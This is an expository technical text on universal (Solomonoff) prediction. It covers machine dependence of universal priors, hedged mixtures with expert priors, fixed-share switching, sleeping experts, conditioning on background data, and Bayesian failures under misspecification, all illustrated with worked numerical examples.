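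Two universal priors can permanently assign different probabilities to a whole sequence even as their predictions converge. In an example of Sterkenburg's, two priors each give a weight of 0.9 to a different computable sequence. On the first prior's high-weight sequence, the first prior's total loss never exceeds 0.152 bits, while the second prior's total loss eventually exceeds 3.3 bits. Both still end up predicting the sequence almost perfectly.

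On some sequences, even the predictions of two universal predictors don't converge, because a limit on the difference in their total loss still lets one deviate from the other again and again if its gains offset its losses. Sterkenburg proves this using a sequence constructed by Hutter and Muchnik, which passes every effective test of randomness but on which some universal predictor does not converge. His thesis corrects his earlier published claim that any two universal predictors are asymptotically equivalent. In contrast, any two of Carnap's inductive methods, a family that includes Laplace's rule of succession, end up agreeing on every sequence because they all approach the observed frequency of ones.

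If the source is computable, two universal predictors both converge to its probabilities with probability 1, so the sequences on which they never agree have probability zero. Someone who believes the source is computable can therefore ignore those sequences. Disagreement over the first few thousand symbols is a much more practical problem, and it arises for ordinary sources.

### The search for a natural machine

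The problem would largely disappear if some universal machine were the natural one. Müller tried to define naturalness without relying on anyone's taste, using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. U_bad can emulate U_nice after reading a single 1, but U_nice needs about a million bits of input to emulate U_bad.

He turned this into a random walk over all universal computers. After reading one input bit, a computer treats the rest of its input as some computer would treat a fresh input, and the walk moves to that computer. At least one of the two possible bits leads to a universal computer, which may be the same one, and if both do, the walk picks between them with equal probability. If the walk had a stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spent at each computer would be a natural weight for averaging the priors of all the computers.

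Müller proved that the walk has no stationary distribution. He constructed a sequence of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on (these are computers, not predictors), in which i random bits take the walk from Mᵢ to Mᵢ₊₁ unless all of them are zeros. The probability of climbing the sequence forever is therefore at least

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.289,

so the walk can drift away and never return. Müller compares the construction to a computer virus, since each computer mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

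Some smaller sets of computers do have a stationary distribution. In one of Müller's examples, a chosen word in the input makes every computer in the set reset and emulate a fixed universal computer. But the weights then depend on the word and on the fixed computer. He also shows that if a set has a stationary distribution, so does the set obtained by applying the same computable permutation to all the computers' outputs. Such a permutation amounts to renaming what the strings describe. For example, a physicist encoding the state of a gas could list positions before velocities or the other way round, and the two encodings can give the same state different complexities. Müller concludes that this ambiguity must make every attempt to remove machine-dependence fail.

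His argument is convincing against criteria based only on how machines emulate each other, because renaming the outputs leaves those relations unchanged. A criterion could still come from elsewhere, such as physics or convention. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the universe itself as the reference machine, and measures the complexity of a message by the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. A forecaster probably could not calculate this without already knowing a great deal of physics, and a universal prior is supposed to work without such knowledge.

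Another proposal is to admit only machines that have a short compiler on some reference machine, and perhaps also to require a short compiler in the other direction. The second requirement is needed to exclude the machine V that penalises every program by 1,000 bits. V has a short compiler on U if κ is simple, since the number 1,000 is easy to describe, and the penalty only appears when V emulates U. U_bad has a short compiler only in the other direction, so only the first requirement excludes it. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) objects that these requirements only move the choice to the reference machine.

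Averaging over machines doesn't avoid the choice either, because the weights on the machines are also arbitrary. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over the machines and proves that, if that prior includes all universal machines, the result is the same class of priors as before.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people agree by convention on a minimal machine. This machine would be a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on because each expects the others to. Individuals then put their own background knowledge and preferred programming languages into a separate component, and the bounds include an explicit term for its influence. The prior still has a subjective part, but forecasters have to disclose it.

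Solomonoff long considered the dependence on the machine a serious flaw and looked for an objective alternative. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, he found an objective universal device but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. He came to see the choice of machine as the right way to include that information. If he was right, the search for a natural machine was a mistake, and the forecaster should choose a machine on which the hypotheses she considers plausible have short programs.

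### Does a factor of 2^1000 matter?

A compiler can easily be thousands of bits long, so two people with different reference machines might disagree by a factor of 2^1000 about the relative weights of two hypotheses. People who consider this a serious philosophical problem have disagreed about whether it matters in practice.

One side argues that an AI with a universal prior would overcome the factor soon after it turned on its senses, before it had to make any important decision. A factor of 2^1000 is 1,000 bits of log odds. Suppose a camera delivers ten million bits per second and the better hypothesis saves a thousandth of a bit on each. That hypothesis gains 10,000 bits on its rival every second and overcomes the factor in a tenth of a second. For short sequences, Rathmanner and Hutter similarly suggest putting prior knowledge in front of the data. If the prefix contains all of scientific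 knowledge, the combined sequence is long, and the choice of machine has little effect on what M predicts next.

The other side replies that no real system could use camera data in this way. To test a fundamental theory against an image pixel by pixel, the system would have to simulate a universe in enormous detail from the beginning. A system with realistic computing power would use rough models of people and objects, so its images would provide little evidence about the details of its fundamental theory. Its beliefs about those details would then depend on the prior, and it could end up resembling a crackpot scientist.

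The first argument assumes an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, whose hypotheses predict every pixel in detail. It doesn't necessarily apply to systems that can be built, because *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows that no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the exact predictor. The second argument assumes limited computing power, so it doesn't directly contradict the first.

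Relevant data can be scarce for the ideal predictor too. The posterior ratio between two hypotheses changes only when they assign different probabilities to what happens. If they assign the same probabilities to everything a camera records, the factor will still be 2^1000 after years of recording. If they differ only about an event that occurs once a year, and each occurrence favours the true hypothesis by one bit, removing the factor takes a thousand years. The optimistic argument is sound for hypotheses that everyday observations can distinguish, but many important questions concern rare events. A total excess of 1,000 bits is negligible compared with a camera's output, but it allows the predictor to give the right answer a probability of only one half on each of a thousand yes-or-no questions that it would have answered with certainty under a better prior.

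## Combining a universal predictor with a high-complexity prior

A forecaster may have a prior P that is better than M for the questions she faces, such as a weather model with a million fitted constants or an expert's table of judgements. M already includes every computable P, but may give it so little weight that the data run out before M's predictions approach P's. She can instead mix the two, giving P a larger weight by hand and keeping M in case P is wrong.

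### The hedged mixture

Let the hedge weight ε be a number between 0 and 1. The forecaster predicts with

Q(x) = (1 − ε) P(x) + ε M(x),

where M is the base method. The regret bound for mixtures, together with M's own guarantee, gives two bounds for every finite sequence x and every computable measure ν:

−log Q(x) ≤ −log P(x) + log 1/(1 − ε)

−log Q(x) ≤ −log ν(x) + K(ν) + log 1/ε.

With ε = 1/16, Q loses at most 0.093 bits more than P, and its guarantee against computable rivals is 4 bits weaker than M's. Both bounds hold on every sequence, so the forecaster doesn't need to know in advance which one she will rely on.

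| Hedge weight ε | Most that Q can lose relative to P | Most that Q can lose relative to M |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1/16 | 0.093 bits | 4 bits |
| 1/1,024 | 0.0014 bits | 10 bits |
| 2^−100 | about 10^−30 bits | 100 bits |

When nobody knows which predictor is better, the usual choice is to weight them equally. For N predictors, this limits the regret to log₂ N bits. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) give this bound in natural logarithms.

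A forecaster with an opinion about P can do better than an equal split. Suppose she thinks that P will turn out to be the better guide with probability p. If she treats the two bounds as costs, her expected cost is

p log 1/(1 − ε) + (1 − p) log 1/ε,

which is smallest at ε = 1 − p. If P fails one time in sixteen, the best hedge weight is 1/16 and the expected cost is 0.34 bits. An overconfident forecaster who chose 1/1,024 instead would expect to pay 0.63 bits, which is hardly worse. The serious mistake is to set ε to zero, or to something like 2^−1,000,000, because then Q has no useful protection if P fails. Several detailed priors can also share the weight 1 − ε. With 1,000 experts and ε = 1/16, Q loses at most 10.1 bits more than the best of them.

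If P is computable, Q is a universal prior, and we can build its reference machine. The machine reads four input bits. If they are all ones, it runs the original machine U on the rest of the input, and otherwise it runs a program for P on the rest. When the input bits are coin flips, the machine runs P with probability 15/16 and U with probability 1/16, so its output has exactly the probabilities Q(x). P has fifteen four-bit codes, and every program for U becomes four bits longer. The machine that made M predict badly used the same construction with a hedge weight of 2^−1000, which added 1,000 bits to every program for U. Favouring one measure does little harm if the programs for everything else become only a few bits longer.

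### A table of 500 predictions

Suppose an expert makes a table, P, that lists the predicted winner of each of 500 future matches and gives each prediction a probability of 0.99. The table records a home win as 1 and an away win as 0. Half of the predictions are ones and they follow no pattern, so on its own the table looks like a record of coin flips.

M is incomputable, so the example uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator instead, a simple rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After n symbols, n₁ of them ones, KT assigns probability (n₁ + ½)/(n + 1) to the next symbol being a 1. Its total loss over 500 symbols is at most 504.8 bits, which it reaches when exactly half of them are ones. With KT as the base method, anyone can calculate the mixture, but the second guarantee covers only rivals that treat the matches as flips of one coin, instead of all computable rivals.

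| Correct calls out of 500 | P's loss | KT's loss, at most | Loss of the mixture with ε = 1/16, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.25 bits | 504.8 bits | 7.34 bits |
| 450 | 338.7 bits | 504.8 bits | 338.8 bits |
| 250 | 1,664.6 bits | 504.8 bits | 508.8 bits |

If the expert is always right, the mixture loses nearly 500 bits less than KT. M could not have matched this without the table, because most lists of 500 calls have no program much shorter than 500 bits, so M would lose about as much as someone guessing. If the expert is right only half the time, P loses 6.64 bits on each wrong call, and the mixture loses more than 1,150 bits less than P.

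When the expert gets 450 calls right, the mixture follows P and loses about 339 bits, but an expert who gave each call a probability of 0.9 would lose only 234.5. The mixture includes P unchanged, so it doesn't correct P's overconfidence. The forecaster can fix this by adding a second copy of the table with its probabilities reduced to 0.9. If she gives that copy a weight of 1/16, the mixture loses at most 238.5 bits.

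### When the detailed prior stops working

Now let the table cover 1,000 matches, with home wins in half of each block of 500. The expert is right about all of the first 500 matches and then only half the time, perhaps because the rules of the sport have changed. After 500 matches, P's total loss is 497.6 bits lower than KT's. P also began with odds of 15 to 1, which adds 3.9 bits, so its lead in log odds is 501.5 bits.

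From then on, P loses an average of 3.33 bits per match and KT loses about 1. P's lead shrinks by 2.33 bits per match, so P keeps most of the weight for about another 215 matches. The mixture makes P's bad predictions during that time, even though a few dozen matches would be enough to show that the table had stopped working. The mixture's total loss over the 1,000 matches is 1,009 bits, compared with 508 for a forecaster who switched from P to KT at the right moment.

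Both bounds still hold, since the mixture is within 4 bits of KT's total. But both compare the mixture with a single component over the whole record, and here no single component predicts well throughout.

The same delay can occur without any change in the source. In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) predicted the characters of Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray* with two models. One used the previous character to predict the next, and the other used the previous two. The simpler model did better for about the first 100,000 characters, by which point it led by about 40,000 bits. The second model has many more parameters to learn, so it predicted better only after that point. A Bayesian mixture kept following the simpler model until about character 310,000, when the two models' total losses were equal. It therefore missed the roughly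 40,000 bits that the second model had saved since overtaking the simpler one in predictive accuracy.

Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon. They say that their two models are very crude, but that in real data it is common for one model to predict better at first and another to predict better later. The phenomenon seems especially likely with a hedged mixture, because a detailed prior is most useful at the start, when the base method has seen little data. If the base method later starts to predict better, the prior's early success delays the mixture's shift toward the base method.

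### Switching between components

*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) adapts the weighted mixture to the case where the best expert changes. Its method, fixed share, adds one step to Bayesian updating. After each symbol, the forecaster updates the weights by Bayes' rule, then moves a fixed fraction α of each component's weight to the others. With two components, P and KT, the forecaster moves a fraction α of P's weight to KT and the same fraction of KT's weight to P.

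Fixed share stops any component's weight from becoming tiny. After the table has called 500 matches correctly, KT's weight in the plain mixture is about 2^−501. Under fixed share with α = 1/999, it is about 1/500, because KT receives a new share of the weight after every match. Once the table stops working, KT takes over after about four matches instead of 215.

Fixed share is still a Bayesian mixture, but its hypotheses are now schedules. Each schedule says which component to follow at each step. Its prior weight is the starting weight of its first component, times α for every switch and 1 − α for every step without one. The usual bound applies: the forecaster loses at most minus the logarithm of a schedule's weight more than someone who followed that schedule. For one switch in 1,000 symbols with α = 1/999, the cost of switching is

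log 999 + 998 log(999/998) ≈ 9.96 + 1.44 = 11.4 bits.

The forecaster never has to list the 2^1000 possible schedules for two components and 1,000 symbols. Herbster and Warmuth point out that the method keeps only one weight per component and does a fixed amount of work on each weight at each step.

| Method | Loss on matches 1–500 | Loss on matches 501–1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 7.25 | 1,664.6 | 1,671.8 bits |
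| KT alone | 504.8 | 500.5 | 1,005.3 bits |
| Hedged mixture, ε = 1/16 | 7.3 | 1,002.0 | 1,009.3 bits |
| P, then KT after match 500 | 7.25 | 500.5 | 507.7 bits |
| Fixed share, α = 1/999 | | | at most 519.3 bits |

Switching also limits the damage from one very bad prediction. Under log loss, a single round of poor prediction can cause a large loss, which *Soft-Bayes* (2019) describes as a special difficulty of this loss function. Suppose the expert P assigns probability 1 to the wrong result in match 501. In the plain mixture, only KT gives the actual result any probability, and its weight is about 2^−501, so the mixture loses about 502 bits. P's weight then stays at zero, however good its later predictions are. With fixed share, the loss is about 10 bits, and P immediately gets some weight back from KT.

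Choosing α = 1/999 required knowing that one switch was likely in 1,000 symbols. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, gives a way to tune the rate automatically, with the same extra loss as estimating the bias of a coin. If the KT rule does the estimating, encoding one switch in 1,000 symbols takes 16.8 bits instead of 11.4.

A constant switching rate has another drawback, because the forecaster pays for possible switches even if none ever happens. At α = 1/999 she loses up to 0.00144 bits per symbol relative to P, which is 1.4 bits over 1,000 symbols but about 1,445 over a million. She has given up the guarantee that her regret relative to P stays below a constant. She can get it back by lowering the rate over time. If α is 1/(t + 1)² after symbol t, the total cost of never switching is

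−log[(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…] = log 2 = 1 bit,

even on an infinite sequence. A single switch after symbol 500 then costs 18.9 bits.

The switch distribution, proposed to overcome the catch-up phenomenon, is general enough to include such a prior. It is a mixture over lists of switch times and predictors, and the forecaster can choose any prior over the lists. Van Erven and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, it predicts at the best achievable rate and still identifies the true model, if there is one, with probability approaching one. In their *Dorian Gray* experiment, it started to follow the second model almost as soon as that model became the better one.

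### Experts that apply only part of the time

Many experts can predict only some of the symbols. A doctor, for example, may know a lot about a patient's heart and nothing about their eyes. A predictor like this is called a sleeping expert, and it is "awake" only for the symbols it predicts.

If the base method is computable, we can include such an expert by having P copy the base method's prediction whenever the expert is asleep. Both components then agree at those steps, so the mixture makes the same prediction and the weights don't change. All of the regret comes from the steps when the expert is awake, where the mixture loses at most 0.093 bits more than the expert. If our expert predicted only 100 of the 500 matches and was right every time, the mixture would lose at most 1.54 bits on those 100 and would predict the other 400 exactly as KT does.

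In a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Chiang and Wyeth took up the harder question of whether M can use sleeping experts without such help. Their first result is that if a complicated source behaves exactly like a simpler one for, say, the first 1,000 symbols, M's expected regret over those symbols is at most about the complexity of the simpler source, even if the complicated one takes a million bits to describe. They extend this to a source that moves through a series of independent sub-environments. The bound is then the complexity of the list of switching times plus the complexities of the sub-environments.

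For M, the sub-environments in this result must be independent, so the predictions for one segment cannot use the earlier segments. This restriction matters less when the experts are computable measures. The rule "follow P for 500 symbols, then follow KT" is itself a computable measure, even if KT uses the whole past, so M's ordinary guarantee covers it, with a penalty of roughly K(P) plus the complexity of KT and of the number 500. The restriction matters for predictors in M's wider class of semimeasures. A computer can approach their probabilities for whole sequences from below, but a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, which the computer may not be able to approach that way.

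Chiang and Wyeth show that a different universal predictor avoids the restriction. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the outputs of random programs, including programs that consult the device. The predictor's hypotheses are rules that turn any past into a prediction, so an expert can take over at any time and use everything seen so far. On every sequence, the predictor's loss is at most the sum of the experts' losses on their own segments, plus the complexity of the experts and of the switching times, and this bound does not require the assumption of a true source.

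M's regret bound is too weak to give the same protection when an expert keeps switching between sleeping and waking forever. Suppose every even-numbered symbol repeats the symbol before it, and an expert knows this but makes no predictions about the odd-numbered symbols. To compare M with this expert, we have to fill in predictions for the odd symbols, for example with a fair coin. M's total loss then exceeds the completed expert's by at most a constant. But the bound still allows M to predict the even symbols badly if it beats the coin by enough on the odd ones. Chiang and Wyeth have not proved that M fails in all the cases that the oracle version handles, but they cite earlier negative results on predicting selected bits as an indication that it fails at least when the switching never ends.

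### Which kinds of success survive the addition of another measure

The bounds on Q concern total log loss. Someone who trusts P may care about something else, such as whether its predictions approach the true probabilities, and adding a second measure could prevent that. In *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) asked whether, when P succeeds on some source in a particular sense, its mixture with an arbitrary measure χ succeeds in the same sense. They use equal weights, but say that most of the arguments don't depend on the weights.

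| Sense in which P succeeds | Does the mixture of P and χ always succeed too? |
|---|---|
| The expected KL divergence per step, averaged over time, tends to zero | Yes |
| The KL divergence, averaged over time, tends to zero with probability 1 | Open in 2006 |
| The KL divergence or the absolute difference in probabilities tends to zero at each step | No |
| The absolute difference, averaged over time, tends to zero | No |

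The positive result holds because the mixture's total loss is at most one bit more than P's. Its average loss over n steps is therefore at most 1/n bits more, which tends to zero as n grows.

Their counterexample for single steps uses a source that always produces ones. P gives a 1 the probability n/(n + 1) at step n, so its predictions approach the truth. The added measure χ gives a 1 probability 1 at almost every step, but predicts badly at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where each number is the square of the one before. At step 65,536 it gives a 1 a probability of only 1/256. Before that step, however, P has a total log loss of 16 bits, because it never gives a 1 full probability, while χ has a total loss of only 7 bits. The mixture therefore puts 512/513 of its weight on χ and gives a 1 a probability of about 0.6%, although P gives it 99.998%. The same thing happens at each later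 step in this sequence, with a larger error each time.

The example for averages of the absolute difference uses a fair coin as the source. P predicts one half at every step except a few very rare ones, where it assigns probability zero to a 1. The added measure predicts a 1 with probability 1/3 at every step. Eventually a 1 occurs at one of the rare steps, P's weight falls to zero, and the mixture predicts 1/3 forever. P's average error tends to zero because the bad steps are so rare, but the mixture's does not.

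These examples are a reason for caution with stand-ins such as KT, but they are much less worrying when the base method is M itself. Q's regret relative to a computable source is then bounded, which is enough, by Solomonoff's theorem, for Q's predictions to approach the true probabilities with probability 1, whatever P is. A mixture can fail in the ways that Ryabko and Hutter describe only if neither component dominates the source.

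M has a similar problem with incomputable sources, because M is itself a sum of many measures. Laplace's rule is one of these measures, and its predictions approach the true probabilities for a coin of any bias. Ryabko and Hutter conjectured that M's predictions do too, but they only sketched an idea for a proof.

### Reweighting a prior by entropy

Bickel (2016), in *Computable priors sharpened into Occam’s razors*, combines standard Bayesian priors with universal ones in another way. He starts with an ordinary prior over processes and multiplies the weight of each process by 2^−H, where H is its entropy rate, the average log loss in bits per symbol of a forecaster who knows the process exactly. Unlike M, the new prior is computable. In one example, each process draws numbers uniformly from 1 to θ and so has entropy rate log θ, which turns a uniform prior over θ into a prior proportional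 to 1/θ.

To justify the factor, Bickel imagines drawing one symbol from the process and another from the universal predictor's forecast after a long record. He conditions the prior on the two symbols matching, and argues that the probability of a match is proportional to 2^−H in the limit. The argument seems to go wrong for a coin that comes up 1 three times in four. After a long record, the universal predictor gives a 1 a probability close to 3/4, so the two symbols match with probability close to 9/16 + 1/16 = 0.625, while the formula gives 0.570. For a fair coin, both figures are 0.5. The proof shows that certain errors are small per symbol, then multiplies them by the number of symbols without checking that the results are still small.

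Even if we accept the factor as a rule, it offers little protection against a wrong prior. The entropy rate of a binary process lies between 0 and 1, so the new weights differ from the old ones by at most a factor of two, and a process with zero weight still has zero weight. Entropy is also a poor measure of simplicity. A fair coin has a very short program but the highest possible entropy rate. The expert's table takes hundreds of bits to write down, but its predictions are nearly certain, so its entropy rate is low and Bickel's factor raises its weight relative to the coin's.

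### Giving M the background data instead

Instead of adding P, the forecaster could give M the data from which the expert learned. Let y be this background record and x the new data. M's predictions for x after reading y come from M(x|y) = M(yx)/M(y). Applying the regret bound to the joint record yx and dividing by M(y) gives, for every computable ν,

−log M(x|y) ≤ −log ν(x|y) + K(ν) − R,

where R is M's regret relative to ν on y. M's regret can never exceed K(ν) in total, so whatever M has already lost on the background data reduces what it can still lose. If K(ν) is 1,000 and M lost 990 bits more than ν on y, then M can lose at most 10 more bits relative to ν on all future data.

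This bound is useful only if ν did well on y. Suppose the source is a fair coin that produced 30 ones in a row, and M lost only 10 bits on them. The coin's predictor, ν, lost 30 bits, so R is −20 and the bound rises to K(ν) + 20. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, prove a tighter bound that, up to a constant, replaces the additional 20 bits with the complexity of the number 20. They also show that K(ν) alone is not always enough, because M can predict the future very badly if the past was atypical of the source.

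Their main results replace K(ν) with a conditional complexity. Let K(ν|y) be the length of the shortest program that computes ν when it can read y. They prove that M's remaining regret is at most

K(ν|y) + K(length of y)

plus a constant. For the proof, they construct a predictor that copies M for the first l symbols and then starts again with a new prior, in which each hypothesis has the weight 2^−K(ν|y). Describing this predictor takes little more than a description of the number l. M therefore gives it a weight of about 2^−K(l), and M's usual guarantee does the rest.

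One of their examples is a sequence that repeats the same image forever. The image is 512 by 512 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel and no pattern, so its complexity is about 6.3 million bits. Solomonoff's original bound allows millions of errors, which is absurd for a sequence that only repeats. After M has processed the image once, a short program can compute the rest of the sequence from it, and the new bound limits the remaining errors to a constant.

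The term for the length of y is usually small, at most about 40 bits plus a constant when y has a billion symbols. It can't be removed in general, because M isn't told where the background ends. Chernov and colleagues consider a source that prints l zeros and then ones forever. As with the run of ones, M gives the change a probability of only about 2^−K(l). Its log loss at the change is therefore about K(l) bits, the information needed to specify when the change happens, as with fixed share. For typical background data, Chernov and colleagues can replace this term with one that does not grow with the length of y.

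Hutter avoids the term completely by putting y on a separate input tape of the reference machine. Each hypothesis ν then has the prior weight 2^−K(ν|y), and M's regret on x is at most K(ν|y). He says that "extra knowledge never misguides", since K(ν|y) is never larger than K(ν) by more than a constant. This is true of the bound, but a smaller upper bound on regret doesn't ensure a lower loss, and misleading background data can still make particular predictions worse.

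Background data can replace the expert's table only if a short program can derive the table from the data. Suppose a 100-bit program can turn an archive of a billion symbols into the 500 calls. If the expert is always right, M's loss on the matches after reading the archive is at most 7.25 + 100 + 40 bits, or about 147, plus a constant. But if the expert relied on private conversations with the players, K(P|y) stays near 500 and the archive doesn't help.

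In an online discussion of whether raw data could replace an organised knowledge base, one person proposed giving a universal agent all past observations, even an unprocessed copy of an internet archive. He argued that the agent would need only a fixed number of extra bits to handle an unfamiliar format, and would then use the data better than people do. His opponent replied that an archive is at first only a long string of characters. To benefit from the statement that light is a wave, the agent has to know what this implies about its future observations, and connecting text to observations may be as hard as building human-level AI. The opponent eventually agreed that an agent with enough knowledge in a form it could learn would make better inferences than people, but he still held that raw data would not help a computable version until somebody had done much more of the intellectual work.

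For the exact M, the theorem supports the first person. The fixed penalty is the length of a program that extracts useful predictions from the archive, and K(P|y) already includes it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this program is short or limit how long a computable system would take to find it. But language models have since acquired a great deal of usable knowledge from raw text, so the opponent's claim was too strong, at least for predictors that learn by training. Developers of such predictors can also add prior knowledge by changing the mix of training data. When the expert's table already exists in machine-readable form, adding it to the mixture carries a penalty of 0.093 bits, and nobody has to work out how the expert produced it.

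## Testing the guarantee when no hypothesis in the mixture is true

Every component of M is a program, so a source whose probabilities no program can calculate has no weight in M. Mixing in another computable prior doesn't change that. M's regret bound still holds, since deriving it requires no assumption about the source. But the bound only limits how much worse M predicts than each computable predictor, so it is only useful if one of those predictors predicts the source well.

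### A coin with an incomputable bias

Suppose the source is a coin whose bias θ has digits that no program can list. The KT estimator is computable, so M's expected loss exceeds KT's by at most the length of a short program. KT averages over all biases, and Hutter gives a general formula for the expected regret of such an average relative to the true source. With one unknown parameter, this regret grows like ½ log n.

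The factor of one half reflects how precisely the data can determine θ. After n tosses, a forecaster can estimate θ to within about 1/√n, and writing a number to that precision takes about log √n = ½ log n binary digits. After 1,000 tosses, √n is about 32, so only the first five binary digits of θ matter much, and a program can contain those five even if it cannot compute the rest. Unless θ is very close to 0 or 1, KT's expected regret is about 4.6 bits after 1,000 tosses, 9.6 after a million and 14.6 after a billion. For a source with ten unknown parameters, the regret would be about ten times as large.

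For a computable bias, Solomonoff's theorem ensures that M's predictions converge to θ with probability 1, because the expected total squared error is finite. For an incomputable bias, the bound on the total squared error grows with log n. Over a million tosses it is about 3.3 plus a constant, so the average error is tiny. But because the bound grows without limit, it allows infinitely many errors of the same size, provided they become ever rarer. It proves that the average error goes to zero, but not that the individual errors do. KT's predictions do converge to θ, and Ryabko and Hutter conjecture that M's do too. A proof of their conjecture would close this gap.

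Since M keeps up with every computable mixture, Hutter sees no need to add a uniform density over all biases to the universal weights.

An incomputable source can be much harder to predict if new incomputable information keeps arriving. Suppose the coin's bias is 3/4 or 1/4 at each step, depending on the next binary digit of Chaitin's constant. Someone who knew the digits would lose 0.811 bits per symbol on average. M loses about one bit per symbol, so its regret relative to the true source keeps growing by about 0.189 bits per symbol. The guarantee still holds because no computable predictor does better in the long run, but M's forecasts are no more useful than assigning probability 1/2 to every symbol.

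### Predicting only the symbols that follow a rule

Some sequences are only partly predictable. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences in which every even-numbered symbol repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered symbols can be anything. Its practical motivation is classification, where a sequence might alternate between images of handwritten characters and the letters they show. A simple rule may connect each image to its letter even if no computable process chose the images.

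As with sleeping experts, M's regret bound alone doesn't show that M will learn such a rule. Hutter asked in 2004 whether M would, and experts tried for six years to answer the question without success.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that M does learn the rule if its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Let f be a program that reads the past and either predicts the next symbol or abstains. If f makes infinitely many predictions and all of them are correct, then rescaled M's probability for the correct symbol tends to 1 at the steps where f predicts. f only has to give an answer on pasts that occur in the sequence. For example, a sequence could list programs one after another, each followed by the first bit of its output. Rescaled M eventually predicts the output bits, even if the choice of programs follows no pattern.

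The proof bounds the probability of the wrong symbol. Suppose f correctly predicts a 1, let z be the past followed by 1, and let y be the past followed by 0. M(y) is the chance that a program fed by coin flips produces output beginning with y. Since f is computable, another machine can run the same programs and stop each one right after its output first disagrees with f's predictions. On that machine, every program whose output would have begun with y prints exactly y and halts.

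The chance that a random program prints exactly y and halts is about 2^−K(y), where K(y) is the length of the shortest program that does so. M(y) is therefore at most a constant times 2^−K(y). Changing the last symbol of a string changes its complexity by at most a constant, so M(y) is also at most a constant times 2^−K(z). Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky showed in 2010 that 2^−K(z)/M(z) tends to zero along every infinite sequence. This means that printing exactly the first n symbols and stopping becomes much less likely than printing them and possibly continuing. M(y)/M(z) therefore also tends to zero, so almost all of the rescaled probability goes to the right symbol.

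Without rescaling, M can fail on the simple rule that even symbols repeat odd ones. The wrong symbol's probability still tends to zero, but M may put much of the remaining probability on the sequence ending. Lattimore and colleagues construct such a case by choosing a number n and extending a string one symbol at a time. Whenever their estimate of M's probability for one continuation exceeds 2^−n, they append the other symbol. Each extension excludes at least 2^−n of M's total probability, so the process must stop at some string. The two continuations of that string then have a combined probability of at most 2^(1−n). The string has a probability of at least about 2^−K(n), because the procedure needs only n to produce it. For large n, M therefore puts almost all of its conditional probability on the sequence ending there.

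They join such strings for larger and larger n and double every symbol, so that the symbol at each even position repeats the one before it. On the resulting sequence, M's probability for the symbol at even positions keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1, though it never falls below a positive constant. Rescaling fixes the problem without increasing the log loss, and Lattimore and colleagues note that it makes the predictions no harder to compute.

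Lattimore and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish how long learning takes. When a program can compute the whole sequence, that program's complexity limits M's total error. They left open whether the complexity of a rule f also limits the total error when f covers only some symbols. They also left open the case of rules that hold only with some probability, such as labels that are right nine times in ten, which is closer to most real classification problems.

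A forecaster who knows in advance which symbols she must predict can get a finite bound more easily by treating the images as given and mixing over all computable rules for predicting the letters alone. The domination argument applies to this mixture too, so if f is always right, her total loss on the letters is at most about K(f) bits. M has no such bound because it also predicts the images.

### Bayesian posteriors that favour bad models

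Most Bayesian models used in practice cover a much narrower class than M does. When the truth is outside the class, statisticians often expect the posterior to settle on the member closest to the truth in KL divergence. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a small example of how misleading a posterior can be in this situation. One hypothesis says that a coin comes up 1 with probability 0.8, and the other says 0.2. They start with equal weights, but the data come from a fair coin, so both hypotheses are equally wrong.

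Each 1 shifts the log odds by two bits towards the first coin, and each 0 shifts them back by two bits. In 100 fair tosses, one symbol outnumbers the other by ten or more over a third of the time. The posterior odds are then at least a million to one in favour of one coin, although both coins are equally far from fair. The regret bound still holds, since the mixture loses at most one bit more than the coin that better predicted the tosses. But with 55 ones and 45 zeros, that coin loses 122 bits, while a fair-coin predictor loses 100.

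The problem can also occur when one hypothesis is clearly the best. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, construct a problem where the best hypothesis can start with any weight below 1 and still be outweighed by worse ones forever. The task is to predict a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, using an infinite list of classifiers. In one version, 60% of the examples are hard and the rest are easy. The best classifier makes errors at random on 20% of all examples. Each of the others gets every easy example right and guesses independently on the hard ones, so it is wrong on 30% overall.

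Bayes' rule requires probabilities, but a classifier outputs only a label. Grünwald and Langford convert the labels to probabilities in a standard way, which assumes that each classifier's error rate is the same on every kind of example. The guessers violate this assumption because they make all their errors on hard examples.

About 600 of the first 1,000 examples are hard, and a particular guesser has a 2^−600 chance of getting them all right. One of the first 2^600 or so classifiers on the list therefore probably has a perfect record. The prior gives the kth classifier a weight of roughly 1/k, so this lucky guesser starts about 600 bits behind the best classifier. The best classifier has a 20% error rate, which gives it a log loss of about 722 bits on the labels. The guesser's posterior weight is therefore higher by roughly 120 bits of log odds.

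More data doesn't help, since 600 and 722 both grow in proportion to the number of examples. Each lucky guesser eventually makes mistakes, but by then another further down the list has a perfect record, so the most probable classifier is always a guesser, with an error rate of 30% on new examples. When the best error rate is 20%, Grünwald and Langford can make the selected classifier's error rate almost 36%. They prove a similar result for a vote weighted by the whole posterior, using guessers that are wrong on slightly more than half of the hard examples.

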